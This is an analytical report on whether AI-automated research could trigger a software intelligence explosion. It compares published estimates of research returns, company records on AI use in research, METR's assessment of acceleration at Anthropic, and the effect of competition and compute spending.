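Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the main published estimates. One is Epoch AI's figure for chess programs, and two come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The other two come from Forethought, one in Eth and Davidson's paper and one in Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

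| Source | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several kinds of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

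The chess estimate has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, keep detailed records of their tests and of how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI used the number of tests as the measure of research input, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting estimate is below the threshold of 1, but by only a little more than one standard error.

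For each of the other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one average rate of improvement, which it combined with broad starting assumptions about r. Its central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch AI gives these estimates less weight than the chess result.

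Ho and Whitfill's high value of r for language models comes from measuring research by the number of published papers on language processing. When they use OpenAI's staff and compute instead, their figures imply an r of about 0.96. The paper count omits work from other fields, such as the image recognition technique borrowed for the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the OpenAI measure omits the university research that the company draws on. If that outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, leaving it out makes r look too low.

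Accounting for growing compute instead lowers the estimates, because it helped to produce the efficiency gains. Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds cut for fixed compute reduces their estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes an allowance for compute, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in steps.

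| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training gives better AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

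Each step changes r by more than the final estimate's distance from the threshold. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2, a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would give a final r of about 1.02, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. They set the range by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three, so it reflects their judgement and isn't a statistical interval.

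Even if r were known, the speed of an explosion would be uncertain. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. With these values, if the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years at λ = 1 and more than three and a half years at λ = 0.5.

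### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

All these estimates assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Yudkowsky disputed this assumption, and Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds it implausible for AI research as a whole.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and compute and human staff stay fixed. AI progress helps by increasing efficiency, so that each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do, and by increasing capability, so that AI can do a larger share of the tasks.

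An intelligence explosion requires AI labour to keep getting cheaper and AI to keep learning new tasks. If AI stops learning new tasks, research is limited by the work only people can do, which is a last-task stall. If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Each kind of progress has its own returns:

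efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

"Efficiency returns" refers to r, measured mainly by the cost of running AI rather than training it. In the second formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks done by humans raises the upper limit on research almost sixfold, partly because all the human researchers can move to the remaining tasks.

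Growth keeps accelerating only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1, and the lower one sets the long-run pace. With efficiency returns of 0.9 and capability returns of 5, the loop would slow down much as it does at r = 0.9.

In this model, the human share can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. The automation threshold is therefore the minimum speed at which AI must keep taking over the remaining work, rather than a fixed share of tasks.

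### What Tadepalli's numbers show

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the human share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. It also requires an estimate of how much research work consists of tasks of each length.

| Input | Central value | Range |
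|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency per year | 1.33 | 0.61 to 2.91 |
| Doublings of research staff per year | 1.24 | 0.92 to 1.66 |
| Doublings of the time horizon per year | 2.78 | 2.27 to 3.40 |
| Share of time-horizon growth that comes from software | 46 percent | 31 to 71 percent |
| Remaining human work that AI takes over with each doubling of the time horizon | 60 percent | 30 to 73 percent |
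| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

At the central values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Both conditions hold, but efficiency growth only 6 or 7 percent slower would put the loop at the threshold.

The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. The 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours, whereas many AI research projects last for months. When Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, the 60 percent drops to 30 percent. Capability returns would then be about 1.4, still above the threshold but no longer far above it.

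To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from the ranges.

| | Median | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 percent |

The median for capability returns is well below 3.45 because the ranges for σ and for the work AI takes over extend further down than up. Each of the two returns has a median above 1, but the lower of the two has a median of 0.99 because it falls below 1 whenever either return does. Only the efficiency return is below 1 in 37 percent of draws, only the capability return in 7 percent, and both in another 7 percent.

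Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the input combinations drawn, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, most of it from before AI did much research, and other reasonable choices would give a different share. The effect of these choices is clearest for efficiency growth, where Tadepalli combines four estimates.

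| What the estimate covers | Doublings per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions | 1.69 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 1.43 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image recognition at a fixed standard | 1.33 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.13 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

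The estimate based on running costs gets the most weight because those costs determine how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. But it covers a small set of models over about a year and a half. Weighting all four estimates equally would lower the combined estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92. Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise it to about 1.26.

The lowest estimate is so low because most of the improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help mainly in large models. Only about 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold gain was independent of scale. Counting only that part is probably too strict for a software loop, which could still look for algorithms that suit the large stock of chips it already has. But that stock wouldn't grow, so it would be wrong to ignore the estimate altogether.

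Efficiency growth is therefore the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that knowing its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a draw leads to an explosion. Knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of METR's time horizon would make almost no difference, because capability returns usually exceed the threshold anyway.

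Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, and limits on it could keep a loop below the threshold even if both conditions held. In the other direction, the model treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker on that task, so the simulation can't produce an explosion driven by much better choices of what to study. The model also doesn't cover full automation. If people had no tasks left, only the efficiency condition would matter, and it holds in just 56 percent of draws.

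### How large an explosion would be before it fizzled

Davidson and Houlden forecast how much progress a software loop would make before diminishing returns slowed it down. They start with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume this immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also assume that compute stays fixed and that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

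They place that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away. Their rough central guess is that training such an AI would take ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They also guess that learning could become ten thousand to ten billion times as efficient as the brain's. They call this the most uncertain part of the forecast.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
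|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20 percent | about 10 percent |

A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of that progress came from more compute, so software would have to improve twice as fast to match it alone. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI or implausibly distant limits.

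In their median case, nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from later acceleration. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is eleven factors of ten away, r falls to 1 once training has become roughly 70 times as efficient. Progress is then only about 30 percent faster than it was just after the jump.

A loop that never accelerated could therefore look, for a while, much like one that did. Davidson and Houlden's equations give about two and a half years of progress in the first year if r starts at 0.9, and about four if it starts at 1.2, with the other parameters at their median values.

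### A plateau or noisy data?

Several central estimates of r lie close to 1. Noisy data explain this much better than the possibility that AI research would hover around the threshold.

The estimates are centred near 1 but spread widely around it. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency returns fall between 0.9 and 1.1 in only about 18 percent of draws. Davidson and Houlden's range implies about a 9 percent chance that r lies in that band. On either set of numbers, r is probably some distance from the threshold, but it could be above or below it.

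The estimates also share much of their data. Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition, Ho and Whitfill estimate it again, and Tadepalli includes it in the average for efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both use the same study of language-model training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had measured something different.

The AI boom could produce a ratio near 1 by itself, since the ratio divides one growth rate by another, and efficiency, staff and compute have all been growing roughly two- to threefold a year. Because they grew together, the data can't show how much of the progress came from researchers and how much from chips. A software loop would have far more researchers and no new chips, and the historical record has no example of that.

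Research in general does not seem to drift towards r = 1 either. Epoch AI's central estimates of r range from about 0.25 for the US economy to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A stall just below the threshold remains possible, but the evidence is also consistent with an r of 0.6 or 1.8.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on the existing records will add little, and that experiments are now the better way to make progress. They also doubt that the growth law would hold under automation. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it would allow any amount of progress in five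 minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

They propose several experiments:

- **Separate the effect of data from that of algorithms.** Experimenters could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data. If most of the gains come from better data, an explosion looks less likely, unless AI can also produce the data.
- **Give researchers different compute budgets at random.** If those with small budgets find nearly as many improvements, a shortage of compute is less likely to hold back a software loop.
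- **Test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones.** Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree because they make opposite assumptions about this.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest going further by randomly varying both labour and compute across teams. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected almost as much progress from doubling the researchers as from doubling both, that would be some evidence against a compute bottleneck, though they would be guessing about a change far smaller than full automation.

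The most informative tests are also the hardest for outsiders to run. Testing whether a new algorithm works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few organisations can afford. Outsiders also lack basic spending data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of their research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI models that do research. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how fast total research input is growing, which is half of the formula for r.

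## What do the AI companies' own records show?

AI companies hold much of the data that outsiders lack, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of it. Their figures show that AI now does a large part of the daily work of AI research. It is harder to work out how much this speeds up research, and harder still to tell whether the speed-up will keep growing.

### More code and more agents

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos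 Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is too high as well.

Surveys like this are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of that report's staff survey, and cited its own earlier research showing that people judge such things badly.

Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain per person is accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less than that. For example, if AI quadruples the speed of two thirds of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only twice as fast.

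OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they were still working fewer hours than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the figure was about $150 in June and early July. He guesses that it jumped when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a new generation of AI quickly led to much heavier use of AI in research, as a feedback loop requires, though heavier use doesn't show how much more the researchers discovered.

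Each OpenAI researcher who runs experiments now runs more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also has far more compute. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to have risen by less than these figures.

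AI can write 80 percent of the code without doing 80 percent of the research. None of these records gives the share of research tasks that AI performs, which the automation threshold depends on.

### METR's estimate

The best public evidence on the pace of progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

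METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on METR's method. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

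METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, this means that Anthropic, now moving at 1.9 times its old pace, would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

The share is much less certain for the start of the period. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly judged that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Another possible cause is the expansion of reinforcement learning after a model's main training. An early 2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, treated the fast progress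 of 2024 and 2025 as partly a temporary effect of that expansion and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's data through October show no such slowdown at Anthropic.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR publicly reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on a stall, but outsiders can't check the evidence and have to take it largely on trust.

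Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI. In a document published in August, the company said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

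In November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed this line. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the models posed little catastrophic risk.

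Anthropic chose the factor of two as a policy trigger. It has no special significance in the growth law, where a loop can be twice as fast as before and still be slowing down.

### Twice as fast once, or faster each time

Two hypothetical laboratories each used to take six months to produce a new generation of AI, and every generation brings the same amount of progress. In the first, AI doubles the speed of research once, with no further speedup. In the second, AI first makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and each new generation makes it another 25 percent faster.

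| | Speed doubles once | Speed rises with each generation |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 3 months | 4.1 months |
| Second | 3 months | 3.3 months |
| Third | 3 months | 2.6 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| First four together | 12 months | 12 months |
| Next four together | 12 months | 4.9 months |

After a year, both laboratories have made two years of progress at the old pace, so an outsider comparing this year with earlier ones would get the same result for both. The second laboratory then makes as much progress in five months as the first makes in twelve.

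METR's headline figure is a comparison of this kind, so it shows that progress at Anthropic got faster, but not whether it is still getting faster. In the second laboratory, the speed of research rises from about 1.5 to 2.9 times the old pace during the year. METR's confidence interval for the average is almost as wide as that rise.

The pace may be rising. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier model's documentation, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. The average would rise like this with every new generation in the second laboratory, but stay the same in the first. However, the increase of 0.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

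The most alarming forecasts depend on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If AI has instead doubled Anthropic's pace only once, the company will make two years' worth of progress next year too, which is fast but not explosive.

A doubled pace is also compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Such a loop still amplifies growth from outside inputs, and a loop strength, G, of 0.5 eventually doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of G was slightly higher. METR's estimate could therefore describe a loop that has nearly reached its full effect and will soon level off, or one that is above the threshold and has just begun to accelerate.

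Even a clear rise in speed from one generation to the next wouldn't show whether self-improvement is above or just below the threshold for an intelligence explosion. The companies keep adding chips and staff, and AI keeps taking over tasks that people used to do. Each newly automated task can give a one-off gain, and a series of these gains looks like sustained acceleration until the tasks run out. The returns threshold for software applies to research on a fixed stock of chips, and no company has published a record of such research.

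### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Whether the tasks run out depends partly on "research taste", the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design and interpretation on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

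They also had 24 human experts do the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

Until December 2025, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months among leading models. Since then, it has doubled about every three months. For a software loop that is short of chips for experiments, doubling the efficiency is like having twice as many chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better taste alone leads to a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in real frontier research as on their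 tasks.

The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be right if research on each task has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose an expert makes most of the progress in the first 20 hours and very little in the next 20. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours is twice as efficient, but it may improve only a little more in the remaining 20. In the growth law, efficiency is closer to a measure of research effort and the final score is closer to a measure of what that effort achieves, so very fast growth in efficiency doesn't guarantee fast growth in final scores.

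The models also got their results without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 final submissions by originality, and it found none with a structural component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, though, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile. The models were also worse at checking whether their gains were real. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

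AI does worse when it has to judge which research is worth doing. In August 2026, Anthropic described TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had chosen the better proposal in each pair. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77 percent of the time, and AI models agreed less often. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what scientists published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the scientists on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

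Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so they would penalize a model for having better taste than the researchers. TasteVal avoids this by running the experiments. But it supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score, and someone judging a research agenda usually has neither.

The two sets of findings are therefore consistent, because AI can be better than experts at reaching a goal and worse at choosing one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

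The companies' records show the split as well. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety with a fixed scoring method. The agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also asked Claude to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and a Claude judge preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, models beat the human choice only about 20 percent of the time. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning, though a plan that directs weeks of work may be only a page long.

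So choosing problems is a good candidate for the last task in a last-task stall. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating. If people always have to spend a fixed amount of time choosing directions for each advance, that time eventually limits the rate of progress.

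### How the acceleration could fizzle

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for an acceleration that fades because data or compute runs short, or because AI improves only at a narrow set of skills. The companies' records are relevant to both possibilities.

OpenAI's records are some evidence that compute is scarce. In August, the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved about 85 percent of that capacity to other models almost immediately. If the company had been short of ideas, it would have left more of those chips idle.

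Running the AI researchers is expensive too. The tenth of OpenAI's research staff who use AI the most each use more than $7,000 of it a day at public prices, or $1.75 million over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. But the chips running these agents could be running experiments instead, and a company can't keep adding agents without buying more chips or getting each agent to use less computing power.

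The danger of narrow progress is harder to assess because METR's estimate mainly covers well-specified tasks, where fast but narrow improvement would show up first. The public record adds to the doubt. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in published progress on algorithmic optimisation, unlike in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle, since simple AI systems had already set new records on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or the records may have come on problems that needed only a little extra search.

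Whitfill and Cunningham say the AI companies released a lot of data in the first half of 2026, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists what else they should publish. The least certain number in its model is how much a given rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. To estimate it, outsiders would need the pace of algorithmic progress for several successive generations of AI, along with the staff, experimental compute and spending on AI researchers behind each one. A single figure for how much faster research has become would not be enough, even if it were accurate.

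### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

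That is strong evidence about what AI can do when a problem is well defined and a computer can check the answer. It applies most directly to the parts of AI research that TasteVal covers. It is weaker evidence about choosing research directions, and it provides little evidence about chip shortages, because a mathematician doesn't have to train a large model to check a proof.

Later that month, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. This forecast depends on the remaining human work being slow to automate, even as AI gets much better at the rest. It allows for more than a decade in which AI makes research several times faster while people still do part of the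 work.

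## What would competition between developers change?

If full automation takes until 2040, Erdil's median date, developers will spend more than a decade competing over research that people still partly do. This competition seems likely to end a stall.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that competition would keep progress going even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," meaning by the Singularity the runaway progress that greater-than-human intelligence would bring.

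Vinge's claim applies only if the Singularity is possible, and just before that sentence he describes a future in which it isn't. Hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because engineers can't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world has very powerful computers, but none of them ever "wakes up", and people probably see the period as a golden age, although progress has ended. This is a last-task stall. Vinge argues only that laws and customs won't hold back something that technology allows, not that competition would end such a stall.

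An argument that competition would end a plateau also depends on three claims. A lead over rivals must be worth paying for even when the improvement behind the lead is small. Rivals must respond by adding chips and staff, shortening the feedback loop and automating more research. These responses must also be large enough to push at least one developer over the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

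### What a small lead is worth

Suppose two developers evenly split a market worth $100 billion a year, and a slightly better model would win one of them another tenth of it. Either would pay up to $10 billion a year for the improvement, even if customers gained only $1 billion from it in total. If both pay, they still split the market evenly and are both worse off, but either would lose market share if it stopped while the other continued.

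Events in the second half of 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its stock market filing, calls this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and links it to a period when its models compared badly with its rivals'. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Media reports attributed this to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2.

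Revenue is an indirect measure of how close the developers are to each other, since it also depends on prices and the time of year. But if one of them were far ahead, a single good or bad release would be unlikely to matter this much, so the first premise looks sound.

### What spending does below the threshold

The growth law shows how much rivals can get by adding chips. Under full automation, software efficiency grows at a rate a, where

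a = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Suppose compute, C, grows at a steady rate g. The factor C^λ then grows at rate λg. Below the threshold β is larger than λ, so the factor A^(λ−β) shrinks at rate (β − λ)a as ideas get harder to find. Together,

growth rate of a = λg − (β − λ)a

While software is growing slowly, λg is the larger term and progress speeds up. If software grows very fast, ideas get harder more quickly than new chips can make up for, and progress slows down. The two terms balance when a = λg/(β − λ). Since r = λ/β, this is the same as

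a = g · r/(1 − r)

This is why software at r = 0.9 eventually doubles nine times for every doubling of compute.

The climb towards that pace can look a lot like an explosion. In the earlier example of r = 0.9, with compute doubling every year and software starting at two doublings a year, the pace rises to 3.3 doublings a year after one year, 4.8 after two and 6.3 after three. An observer would see progress accelerate every year, even though the software loop stayed below the threshold.

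The difference appears when compute stops growing. Below the threshold, the pace falls from nine doublings a year to 5.3 after one year, 3.8 after two and about two after five. The proportional fall is the same for any r below 1, as long as the loop had settled into its long-run pace. Above the threshold, progress would keep accelerating on existing chips.

If spending stopped growing, the effect would be more gradual, because new chips would keep arriving. If purchases had doubled every year before levelling off, and chips lasted six years, the total stock would still triple over the next five years. After that, each year's purchases would only replace old chips.

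The same equation shows how much extra research compute a developer needs for a given software lead. Once the pace has settled, software efficiency rises in proportion to C^(r/(1−r)), where C is research compute, so a developer with more compute than its rival has better software by a constant factor. The last column of the table assumes that the rival can't copy anything.

| r | Software doublings a year if compute doubles every year | Extra compute needed to keep software twice as good as a rival's |
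|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 700 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 35 percent |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 percent |
| 0.95 | 19 | 4 percent |

Competition should therefore be most intense just below the threshold, where a developer can double its software advantage with 8 percent more chips. At r = 0.25, doubling it takes eight times as many chips, and most companies would give up.

More spending doesn't raise r, and neither do more competitors. If twenty developers have the same r, their self-improvement loops all slow in the same way, so the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is no higher than the chance that a particular one does.

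A shorter development cycle doesn't move the threshold either, but it makes growth above the threshold much faster. Burtsev measures feedback by a reproduction number, R, which is above 1 when gains amplify. At R = 1.2 with a six-month cycle, a small extra gain in capability takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much the developer spends. Cutting the cycle to three months halves that time. So if something else pushed rival developers past the threshold, their race to shorten the cycle would make the explosion faster.

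### Whether the spending will keep growing

The largest companies are still increasing their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz.

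Below the threshold, though, the pace of software progress depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there is. If research compute grew by 84 percent a year, software at r = 0.9 would approach about eight doublings a year. Spending of a trillion dollars in 2027 would be about 37 percent more than in 2026. If compute grew only that fast, it would support about four doublings a year, so software progress could slow even while spending set a record every year.

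This is only a rough illustration, because much of the money goes to buildings or to chips that serve customers, and a dollar buys more computing power each year.

The money is also getting harder to find. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell by 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, which owns Google, lost almost 13 percent of its market value on 29 October, the worst trading day in its history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

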